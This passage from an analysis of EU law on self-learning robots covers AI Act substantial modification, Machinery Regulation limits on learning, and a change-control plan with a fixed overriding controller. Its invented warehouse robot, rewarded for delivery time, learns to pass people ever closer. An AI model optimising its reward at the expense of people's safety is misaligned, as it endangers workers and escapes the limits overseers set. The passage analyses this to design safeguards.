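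The second condition depends on older product laws, most of which take no account of whether software learns. Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that relying on these laws leads to a classification that neglects risks specific to AI. If product law never requires an outside assessment, the system stays outside Article 6(1), however much its behaviour changes after sale. But a system can be high-risk under that article even where product law lets the maker assess the product itself by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards written to match EU law. The EU's July 2026 amendment confirms that the maker may still assess the product itself in such cases, provided it also follows standards or specifications covering the AI Act's own requirements.

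The full set of duties applies to high-risk systems in products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, toys and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers write matching requirements into the law on each product. The same amendment moved machinery to Section B, so the example robot now falls under that section. The full duties still apply to surgical robots, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component.

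A warehouse robot with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, which is listed in Section A. But under the European Union's amendment, a product does not meet the second condition if it needs outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or interference problems that do not affect health and safety. The Wi-Fi should therefore not bring the robot back under the full rules.

Other functions could bring the robot back under the Act's full rules. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including some in the management of workers, and the transfer of machinery does not affect that list. If the example robot's software also timed the packers and ranked them for their manager, the full rules would probably apply to that function.

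To illustrate the full rules, this section uses an invented rehabilitation robot, a powered frame that supports patients relearning to walk after a stroke. Its software learns from each session how much of a patient's weight to carry, and locks the frame when it detects a stumble. This example assumes that medical device law requires a notified body to assess the robot. The software is a safety component because a failure could drop the patient.

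### Changes that the provider planned

Under Article 3(23), a change after sale can be a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

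The system then needs a new conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the same customer keeps using it. The Product Liability Directive is less clear about a modified robot that stays with the same owner.

The provider does not have to redo every test after a change. Under the European Commission's general guide to product rules, makers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, points this out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

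Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered the changes.

These provisions use different words, and a maker could try to exploit the difference. It might foresee and document that the rehabilitation robot could learn to carry less weight, but never decide how little would be safe. Article 3(23) excludes changes that are merely "foreseen", so the maker could argue that it needs no new assessment. The better reading is that Article 43(4), as the more specific rule, requires more than a prediction. Otherwise a maker could avoid every new assessment by listing everything that might go wrong.

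Nobody can determine in advance the exact parameters a robot will learn, so if the rule required that, no on-device learning could satisfy it. A provider can instead set limits, such as always carrying between 30% and 70% of a patient's weight, and show that the robot is safe anywhere within them. Schnurr likewise thinks learned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

With on-device learning, the software has to enforce those limits, because checking the weekly records would reveal a breach too late. If the robot drops to 25% support during a session, a patient is already being held up by a system that nobody has assessed.

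It is less clear whether the special rule covers a locked model that the maker retrains and sends out as an update. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits on-device learning better. The uncertainty may not matter much, because Article 3(23) also excludes changes the provider planned.

### What the provider has to write down

Annex IV, point 2(f) of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes. For the rehabilitation robot, the documentation would have to describe the 30% and 70% limits, the learning rule, the data it uses, and the mechanism that rejects changes outside the limits.

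The provider must also record what it designed the system to optimise. For the example robot, the entry would have been "delivery time", and an assessor could have asked why distance from people was missing. The documentation includes dated and signed test reports, a description of the provider's changes to the system over its life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

Providers must keep all this documentation for ten years after they place the system on the market, which matches the basic ten-year limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive. An update released in year nine does not extend the period unless it amounts to a new system.

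The notified bodies that read the documentation need to understand learning systems. They will apply for authorisation by type of technology, and the European Union's amendment created a separate code for AI systems "that learn from their environment". Bodies already authorised under the Section A product laws can assess high-risk AI in the meantime if they meet conditions, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

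### Duties that continue inside the limits

A provider that keeps its system within the planned limits avoids a new assessment, but its other duties continue. Under Article 9, it must manage risks throughout the system's life and take account of what it learns from monitoring. It must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible before relying on warnings and training. If therapists report that patients stumble more often at 35% support, the provider must take those reports into account even though 35% is within the limits.

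Article 9 is weaker on testing because it doesn't expressly require the provider to repeat the tests after each learned change. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, but the only firm deadline is before the system goes on the market or into service.

Article 15(4) requires providers to design learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later operation. Suppose the rehabilitation robot gives too little support and the weakest patients stop coming. Its later records then come mostly from stronger patients who coped, and it learns to give even less support. A therapist's separate assessment of each patient, including those who left, would help break the loop.

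Article 15 is about accuracy and robustness, so "biased" more plausibly covers any systematic error than only unfair treatment of particular groups. A maker might argue for the narrower meaning, which would exclude the example robot because its close passes just produced more records of close passes.

Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check whether the system still complies. The original Act would have required a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but the EU's amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

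Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. Device law instead governs the reporting of physical injuries caused by medical devices, so for the rehabilitation robot the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a robot learns on the device, switching it back on could have the same effect, because its software would change as it worked. But the rule covers only the provider's own investigation, so it doesn't stop a customer from resetting the robot or putting it back to work.

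### Retraining on similar data

The difficult cases are changes that look routine. In one of Schnurr's invented examples, an employer has a system that ranks job applicants and retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the system may become slightly better for some demographic groups and worse for others. Schnurr treats the case as unresolved.

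The rehabilitation robot could have the same problem. Suppose its maker tests the stumble detector on 1,000 recorded stumbles, 100 of them by patients who use a walking stick.

| Stumbles detected | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a stick (900 stumbles) | 875 | 895 |
| Patients with a stick (100 stumbles) | 95 | 85 |
| All patients (1,000 stumbles) | 970 (97%) | 980 (98%) |

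The detector has improved overall, but it now misses 15 stumbles by patients with sticks instead of 5. If the documentation required it to detect at least 93% of stumbles in each group, the update is outside the plan and probably a substantial modification. If it required only 95% overall, the maker can say the update went as planned, even though the patients most likely to fall are less safe.

### A replaced underlying model

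In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer one, and the accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. Robot makers that build on another company's model, as Physical Intelligence's customers do, could face this question each time they switch to a new version.

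A provider cannot describe a model that nobody has built yet. It could plan to accept any successor that passes a fixed set of tests. This plan seems reasonable for a slightly larger version of the same model, but much less so for a model with new abilities, because tests written for the old model are designed to catch the old model's mistakes. A complete replacement should usually need a new assessment unless the provider can show that the new model fails in the same ways as the old one.

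The provider also has to know that the replacement is happening. Schnurr finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should tell each other about modifications, so a robot maker should require notice of them in its contract with the supplier.

Trying the new version on a few customers' robots first would be sensible, but its legal status is uncertain. The Act exempts testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that if the older version is already on sale, a trial could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. Article 60 allows testing of high-risk systems with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The European Union's amendment extended this option to products in Section A.

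### A change that makes another system worse

Schnurr's hardest case is a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using a more sensitive alarm for those A rated high-risk. A's provider recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan included in its first assessment, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. C is unchanged but may now work less well, because its provider tested it with A's old estimates.

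Suppose A moves 100 of every 1,000 patients from high to low risk, and 20 of those 100 later deteriorate. If C detects 95% of deteriorating patients on the sensitive setting and 85% on the looser one, it now misses three of the 20 instead of one.

The update to A was planned, and C has not changed, so probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The best remedy in the Act is Article 72, which requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. C's provider should notice the extra missed cases, but only if it receives enough data from the hospital, and by then some patients may have been harmed. A's provider could prevent this by warning the hospital before the update.

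Variant A of the example robot has the same problem inside one machine, because what the route planner learned made the unchanged stopping function less effective. But in this case, one maker is responsible for both parts and can test them together.

### How broad can the first assessment be?

Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because its scope determines which later changes need a new one. A broad definition leaves the system more room to learn but should require more evidence. If the rehabilitation robot's maker has to run 400 test sessions at each level of support, in ten-point intervals, a range of 30% to 70% takes 2,000 sessions and a range of 10% to 90% takes 3,600.

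The cost of producing evidence restrains the maker only if somebody demands that evidence. A notified body can reject a vague plan for a medical robot. But providers assess their own systems for the uses in Annex III other than biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The maker of software that ranks warehouse staff could therefore write a very broad plan and approve it itself, although the authorities could challenge it later.

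Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally fall outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies are not discouraged from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the think tank's members that supported or contributed to the project behind his paper. Such companies would benefit from this approach, though he writes in a personal capacity. He also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

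A robot that drifts by a few millimetres a day needs a check on its cumulative change. The Act arguably requires one already. Compliance is a property of the whole system, and Article 3(23) refers to the initial assessment, so it is natural to compare today's robot with the one the assessor saw rather than with yesterday's. A monthly comparison would cost the maker little if it has kept the original tests.

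### Dates and missing guidelines

The duties for high-risk systems apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

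Systems sold before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole model line, according to the preamble to the European Union's amendment. This gives makers a reason to launch early, because a maker that sells one rehabilitation robot in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting these duties, though device law still applies.

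It is uncertain whether learning ends the exemption. The maker will say that the design is the learning rule, which has not changed. An authority could answer that the robot no longer has the design that went on sale, because it now supports patients differently. The technician and the maker have the same disagreement about the example robot.

The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* page gives no deadline for them. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on various practical questions during the year. On 19 May the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026), but that draft predates the transfer of machinery. The guidelines on substantial modification had not been published when Schnurr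 wrote in June, and apparently still had not been by early December.

He suggests that they list changes that do and do not count, and points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That draft uses worked examples to separate routine software updates from those that create new risks or increase known ones. For learning robots, the most useful example would be one where no single change is large enough to count.

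## What must a learning robot satisfy under the EU Machinery Regulation?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, which assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for any moving machine. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives two more reasons for new rules: makers may be unable to assess all the risks of machine learning before a machine is sold, and software updates can change how it behaves afterwards. A robot that reached the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale.

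### Who has to check the robot

Every maker must assess its machine against the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation and declare that it meets them. Annex I lists, in two parts, the categories of machinery that may also need outside assessment. A notified body must always assess products in Part A. For products in Part B, the maker may do the assessment alone if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm. A machine in neither part needs only its maker's assessment.

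Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Safety components are sold separately and can be software alone. Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately. In that case, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

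Variant B of the example robot, whose stopping function learns, belongs in Part A. If the robot's maker developed the function, point 6 applies. If the maker bought it from a specialist, the specialist needs the notified body under point 5. The maker then doesn't need a second certificate just for building the component into the robot, according to recital 54 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which reproduces the text that Parliament approved.

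The maker can choose between three procedures for Part A, some of which suit learning machines better than others. In an EU type-examination, the notified body examines a design and a specimen, then issues a certificate for up to five years. The maker must report every modification to the approved type that may affect compliance, and each one needs additional approval, even if it was planned. A stopping function that changed every day might therefore need approval every day. The maker could argue that the approved type is the learning rule and its limits, so learning within those limits does not modify the type.

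Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's system for designing, testing and inspecting its products, and audits it periodically. This seems to suit monthly retraining better, because the maker has to report changes to its procedures rather than each new model. The remaining option, having every robot examined individually, makes little sense for a fleet.

In variant A, the route planner learns but the stopping function does not. If the planner has no safety function, the robot is on neither list and no outside body has to assess it. The scanner might be in Part B if another company sold it as a separate product, but an assessment of the scanner would not cover the planner.

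The maker's own risk assessment could change this. Under Article 3(4), a safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which excludes pure performance optimisation under the AI Act, did not change that definition. Suppose the maker wrote in its risk assessment that people beside the robot are safe because the planner keeps the robot 1 metre away from them. The planner then carries out a protective measure, and because it also learns, the robot arguably needs a notified body. If the maker left the planner out of the risk assessment, it has to explain what else protects people beside the robot, and in the example nothing else did.

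### Does the maker's own risk assessment close the gap?

Annex III applies to all machinery, whether or not Annex I lists it. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise during the machine's life and are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. Under recital 32, the assessment should also address software updates that the maker already foresees, so it should cover foreseen retraining and fleet learning.

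Recital 32 refers to risks that arise "due to" an intended evolution. This supports the view that the maker need only have intended the learning, while the hazard need only be foreseeable, as closer passes were in variant A. The maker might argue that it intended faster deliveries, not closer passes, so the shrinking distance was not an intended evolution. But makers don't intend hazards, so on that reading the duty would cover almost none of them.

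After identifying the hazard, the maker must first remove or minimise it through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. A maker that could build in a minimum distance may not rely on a warning in the manual instead.

A requirement for autonomous mobile machinery applies even more directly to the accident. The machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, or carry devices that detect anyone nearby who could be at risk, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The scanner in variant A, which covered only the space ahead, may have met this requirement on the day of sale but not in month five. A maker that had assessed how the robot might change would have had to make the scanner cover the sides too, or keep the distance fixed.

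Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a function that alerts a remote supervisor to dangerous situations, and they must not run while that function is inactive. If the robot had alerted its supervisor to every pass closer than 80 centimetres, the first alert would have come before the end of the second month.

The regulation therefore requires the maker in variant A to deal with the hazard, whether or not a notified body is involved. Authorities can demand the maker's documentation and order the withdrawal of even a compliant machine if it presents a risk, but they will probably check an ordinary delivery robot only after an accident or a complaint. After an accident, a breach of Annex III could help the technician by supporting the Product Liability Directive's presumption that the robot was defective.

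### What the machine may not learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, also restricts learning directly. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, even while the machine is learning.

Variant B clearly breaks this rule, because the stopping distance fell from about a metre to 0.4 metres. A notified body that understood the design should have refused to certify it. Section 1.2.1 repeats the ban for settings and rules in general, without mentioning safety functions, so the ban seems to apply to the route planner in variant A too.

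Taken literally, the ban would rule out most learning, because almost any change in how a robot drives could be hazardous somewhere. It is more sensible to let the maker show which changes are harmless and require it to block the rest. If the maker expects crates to stick out by at most 45 centimetres and allows another 30 centimetres for a person's movements, the robot may learn to pass people at any distance of 75 centimetres or more. The example robot would have reached that limit just after its second month.

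Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. This rule does little to protect the technician, since a robot that carries a crate past someone at 0.4 metres is still doing its defined task in its usual aisle. The maker could define the movement space to exclude a strip around every person, but the regulation does not clearly require this.

It must also be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine so that it stays safe. A maker that shuts down its update service while its robots keep learning probably breaches this requirement, unless customers can correct the robots themselves, for example by restoring an earlier version.

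### When a learned change is a substantial modification

Under Article 3(16), a physical or digital change after sale is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

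The condition about new protection, which the AI Act's test lacks, makes whether a change is a substantial modification depend on the repair. If the drift to 0.4 metres requires side scanners connected to the stopping function, the condition is met. If a few lines of code can restore the 1-metre distance, it probably isn't. A lawyer could argue that the code is itself a protective device, since Annex III defines one as any device, other than a guard, that reduces risk. But recital 26 refers to "new significant protective measures", which hardly describes a few lines of code. The same drift could therefore be a substantial modification of one robot and not of another, even if both were equally dangerous.

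This test also affects compensation, because the Product Liability Directive uses it too. The test is so narrow that a warehouse robot's learning will rarely restart the ten-year limit on claims.

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Consumers who modify their own machines are exempt. Article 18 does not fit on-device learning, because no person carries out the change. The maker wrote the learning rule, so it is the obvious candidate for the person who modified the robot, but it already has these duties as the manufacturer.

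Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected", even if the modification is not substantial. An integrator that retrains a robot and resells it could therefore become its manufacturer without adding guards or sensors.

### What does "self-evolving" mean?

*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats the coverage of systems with "self-evolving behaviour" as part of a central feature of the Regulation, but lawmakers never defined the phrase. It could be read narrowly to cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or broadly to include models locked before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training.

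The wording favours the narrow reading. Annex I refers to both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and if every trained model were self-evolving, the first term would add nothing. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats them as separate properties. Annex III refers to hazards that arise from evolution during the machine's life, which makes little sense for a model that stopped changing before it was sold. Recital 55 rules out compulsory outside assessment for software that cannot learn or evolve and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and a locked model can no longer learn.

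Recital 55 also gives the broad reading some support. Its exclusion has two conditions joined by "and", and a locked neural network may not meet the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour step by step. Recital 54 supports the broad reading more strongly. Lawmakers wanted outside assessment because these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, and a locked network that detects people is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

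Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, favours the broad reading. It argues that the law applies based on a system's adaptability, regardless of when the learning took place, so most safety components based on machine learning would need the stricter treatment. Intertek cites no provision for this and would gain from more certification because it sells assurance services for AI. Its concern is still reasonable, since a locked detector can fail to recognise a person in unfamiliar clothing as easily as one that keeps learning.

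The table shows who would have to assess a trained system that detects people and stops the robot.

| Stopping function | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learns on the device, as in variant B | Notified body | Notified body |
| Locked and built in by the robot's maker | The robot's maker | Notified body |
| Locked, with retrained versions sent by the maker | Probably the robot's maker | Notified body |
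| Locked and sold as a separate component | The component's maker if harmonised standards cover it fully, otherwise a notified body | Notified body |

The dispute does not affect variant B as described. It matters most for locked detectors that robot makers build into their own machines, which are much more common than detectors that learn in use. It is less clear whether retrained models count, because the robot does not change itself but its behaviour changes with each update from the maker. A system with a frozen network and a growing memory, like the one from Skylark Labs, should count even on the narrow reading, because the Regulation's entries refer to behaviour rather than parameters.

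The narrow reading fits the present text better, though the reasons in recital 54 suggest that lawmakers should have covered more. The Commission can amend Annex I through delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers granted by lawmakers), so it could add locked detectors to the list explicitly instead of stretching the word "self-evolving" to cover them.

Official guidance may settle the matter sooner. In April 2026 the editors of the Commission's guide to the Regulation were still working on safety functions and substantial modification, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from CECE, the construction equipment makers' association. The guide was due in the last quarter of 2026. Draft chapters dated 18 October explain some Annex III requirements, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, warns that they may still change. Until the Commission publishes a final answer, a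 maker with a locked, built-in detector can avoid the risk of choosing the wrong procedure by going to a notified body anyway.

### What the safety standards offer

A machine built to harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the regulation, but only with the requirements those standards cover. CECE reports that the Commission wants to carry over most of the standards written for the 2006 directive. Those standards are unlikely to cover learning in much detail, because the directive had no rules on it.

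ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and its installation in another. It relies on safety functions that engineers specify and validate in advance, and it appears to contain no dedicated requirements for robots that learn in use. Because it is mainly about robot arms, the maker of a wheeled delivery robot would more likely turn to ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks. That standard focuses on detecting people in the truck's path, but the technician was standing beside the path.

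Documents other than the robot standards also cover learning. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, as an initial attempt to deal with the limits of learning. The draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing machinery risks, includes the report's contents and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes risk factors and methods for using AI in safety-related functions. Technical reports offer information rather than requirements, so following one does not give a maker the presumption that its machine complies.

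### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime

Under the original AI Act, a stopping function that learns would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In July 2026, an EU amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission must now add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block each act, normally within two months.

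The new requirements must reflect Section 2 of Chapter III and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) summarises the main duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The requirements will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which depends on whether product law requires outside assessment. These duties will therefore not apply to the route planner in variant A either if the robot is on neither list in the Machinery Regulation.

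The argument for the move is that it reduces duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a maker should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation, which would be a real saving for a small robot company. But when the Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in 2021, it said the AI law would leave conformity assessment to the machinery rules, with one risk assessment for the whole machine. The Commission therefore never planned two full assessments, although makers would still have had to work with two sets of requirements.

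The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the move in an article for Social Europe. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The ETUC fears that workers will have weaker protection until 2028 and that the Commission may weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. In the meantime, makers can use AI Act standards to show that they comply with the machinery rules on high-risk AI. The ETUC replies that standards cannot create legal duties, only help makers meet them.

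The ETUC is right about standards, but the transfer is not the main cause of the delay. Machinery would have had to wait even if it had stayed in Section A, because the AI Act's own duties for products now start on the same date. But the transfer will create a gap if the Commission misses the deadline, because AI in surgical robots would have to meet binding requirements that AI in warehouse robots would not. The ETUC's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is fair on data governance and bias, but it overlooks the limits on learning in Annex III.

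The meaning of "self-evolving" also matters to workers, as the forklift shows. If its maker built in a detector and locked the detector before sale, the forklift may be on neither list in Annex I under the narrow reading. No notified body would have to examine the detector, and the new AI requirements would not apply either.

### No special rule for changes planned in advance

The AI Act's exemption for learned changes that the provider determined in advance is in the fourth paragraph of Article 43, which is not among the provisions that the Commission must transfer. The Commission probably cannot add this exemption by itself, because its new power covers only the requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. That regulation defines a substantial modification in Article 3 and sets out the procedures for notified bodies in other annexes.

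The omission will matter little to most makers, since Article 3(16) already exempts changes they foresaw or planned. This exemption is easier to meet than the AI Act's, because a maker can rely on having foreseen a change even if it set no limit on it. If its robots then drifted to a dangerous distance, the maker would be breaking the rules in Annex III on what a machine may learn but would not need a new assessment.

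The lack of an equivalent to Article 43(4) affects a maker with a type-examination certificate more, because it needs additional approval for modifications that may affect compliance and has no express exemption for the ones it planned. The Commission may still require it to describe those changes, because Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act includes a duty to document them. The maker of a variant B robot could therefore have to write much of a change-control plan with no guarantee that the notified body will approve the changes.

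## What would a change-control plan for a learning robot contain?

No law yet requires the maker of a warehouse robot to put its planned changes into a single document, but existing rules supply many of the parts such a plan would need. The Machinery Regulation limits what a machine may learn, and the American PCCPs show how a maker can set its tests before it trains the next version. UN Regulation No. 156, an international rule on software updates, already covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles, and much of it would also suit warehouse robots. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the original 2021 text.

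The plan in the table is for variant A of the example robot, in which the route planner learns and the stopping function does not. It assumes the maker retrains the planner monthly on data from a fleet of 1,000 robots. All the terms in the middle column are invented. The last column lists existing rules that require or recommend something similar, including some that do not apply to this robot.

| Part of the plan | Terms for the example robot | Related rules |
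|---|---|---|
| What may change | Routes, timing, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, and passing distances of 75 centimetres or more | AI Act and Machinery Regulation, on planned changes |
| What may never change | The 75-centimetre minimum, the speed limit, the controller that enforces both, and the reward | Machinery Regulation, on changes that could lead to hazardous situations |
| Permitted data | Customers' trips, with no site supplying more than 5%, plus some of the original training data | FDA guidance, on data management |
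| Tests before release | 60,000 simulated passes without a failure, and a comparison with every earlier release | FDA guidance, on comparison with the original and latest versions |
| Trial | 20 robots at four sites for ten working days | None that requires a trial |
| Monitoring | Weekly figures for each robot | AI Act, Article 72 |
| Rollback | Return to the last safe version after any of four triggers | Machinery Regulation, on correction at all times; UN Regulation No. 156, on failed updates |
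| Version records | A copy of every release until ten years after the last sale | Machinery Regulation, on logs; UN Regulation No. 156, on documents |
| Signatures | The developer, the tester and the head of safety | UN Regulation No. 156, on the maker's signed declaration |
| New assessment | Any change outside the plan, and a full review every two years | AI Act and Machinery Regulation, on substantial modification |

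### What may change

The 75-centimetre minimum is the sum of the earlier allowances of 45 centimetres for the crate and 30 for a person's movements. The planner starts at 1 metre and may learn any distance above the minimum. The maker therefore has to show that every distance in the range is safe, but doesn't have to predict which one the robot will settle on.

The reward is on the fixed list because a new reward doesn't change the robot's behaviour immediately but affects everything it learns afterwards. Customers' settings need limits for the same reason. UN Regulation No. 156 counts a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update, and the plan treats a change to the warehouse's target for deliveries per hour the same way. The customer can choose only from targets that the maker has tested.

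Some changes involve no software. In a paper for CERRE, Schnurr suggests sorting changes to AI systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation that oversees them. If the maker began to review the robots' records every three months instead of every week, the robots would stay the same, but the maker would find out about a bad habit much later. The plan therefore has to cover the review schedule too.

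### A fixed controller that overrules the learned one

No test of this month's planner can show that next year's will stay 75 centimetres away from people. A second, much simpler program can enforce the distance if it never learns, has its own sensors, and sits between the planner and the motors. It would work in four steps:

1. Twenty times a second, the planner proposes a speed and a direction.
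2. The fixed controller reads its own laser scanners, which cover the front and both sides of the robot. It treats anything that is not on its map of shelves and walls as a person.
3. It calculates the robot's path if the robot followed the planner's command for a moment and then braked fully.
4. If that path stays at least 75 centimetres from every such object, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the controller brakes.

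For a person standing in the robot's way, the controller has to react at a distance of

*d* = 0.75 + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, *d* is 1.18 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second and 1.65 metres at 1.5. Somebody walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would cover almost another 1.8 metres before it stopped from the higher speed, so the scanners need a range of at least 3.4 metres. If the planner could learn to drive faster than that, the range might no longer be enough, which is why the speed limit is fixed too.

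The controller also affects what the robot learns. In the earlier example, passing a person closely saved 1.5 seconds. If a close pass now ends in a five-second stop, a reward for speed favours the wide pass. The planner will probably still settle just above 75 centimetres, so that distance has to be safe in everyday use, not only in an emergency.

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly takes over while it can still return the system to safety.

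The most convincing evidence from real use is a system that American F-16s have carried since 2014, which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It overrules a human, but the same method applies to a learned program because it uses only the aircraft's path, whatever the reason the aircraft is on it.

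Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning software in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their "shield" checks each action the program chooses against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that would break it. The program can still learn by trial and error. The evidence comes from simulated tasks, and the shield guarantees compliance with the rule only if its model of its surroundings is correct.

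A backup controller is most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the planner. If the planner steers too close to a person in one pass in 10,000, and the controller misses one in 1,000 of those cases, the robot comes too close once in 10 million passes. But if both rely on the same scanner and it fails to detect a person in dark clothing, both fail together, and multiplying their failure rates understates the risk.

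There are also harms that the fixed controller cannot prevent, even when it works as designed:

- **Hidden people.** Somebody may step out from behind a stack of pallets too late for the robot to stop.
- **Wrong assumptions about the load.** If a crate sticks out by 60 centimetres instead of 45, a robot at the minimum distance leaves only 15 centimetres.
- **Worn brakes.** If braking weakens from 1.5 to 1 metre per second squared, a robot at top speed stops about 37 centimetres later than the controller calculated.
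- **Harm without contact.** The robot may startle a worker on a ladder by braking sharply.
- **Harm from stopping.** A robot that halts in front of a fire exit has kept its distance from everyone and is still dangerous.

In variant B, where the stopping function learns, the plan would keep a fixed stop underneath the learned one. The learned detector could trigger extra stops but never cancel one triggered by the fixed controller. The robot might then learn to stop too often, which would be a nuisance, but it could not learn to come closer than the fixed controller allows.

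### Data for the next version

At least 20% of each training set comes from the original demonstrations, so the planner still trains on some examples of wide passes. The distances come from the fixed controller's scanners, which do not depend on the learned model. A trip counts as a failure if the controller blocked a command, even if the crate arrived on time.

The 5% limit on each site's share reduces the effect of one customer's bad habits, or of sabotage. As in a medical PCCP, the test scenes come from sites that supply no training data. They include visitors, people kneeling beside lift doors and badly loaded crates, because a test set showing only upright workers in bright vests would not cover the kind of accident in the example.

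### How many test runs are enough?

Injuries are too rare to serve as the test. In the invented figures used earlier, a robot with a fixed minimum distance of 1 metre injures someone once in 2 million trips. To show that a new version is at least that safe, the maker would need about 6 million trips without an injury, which would take the whole fleet two months, and it would have released two more versions by then.

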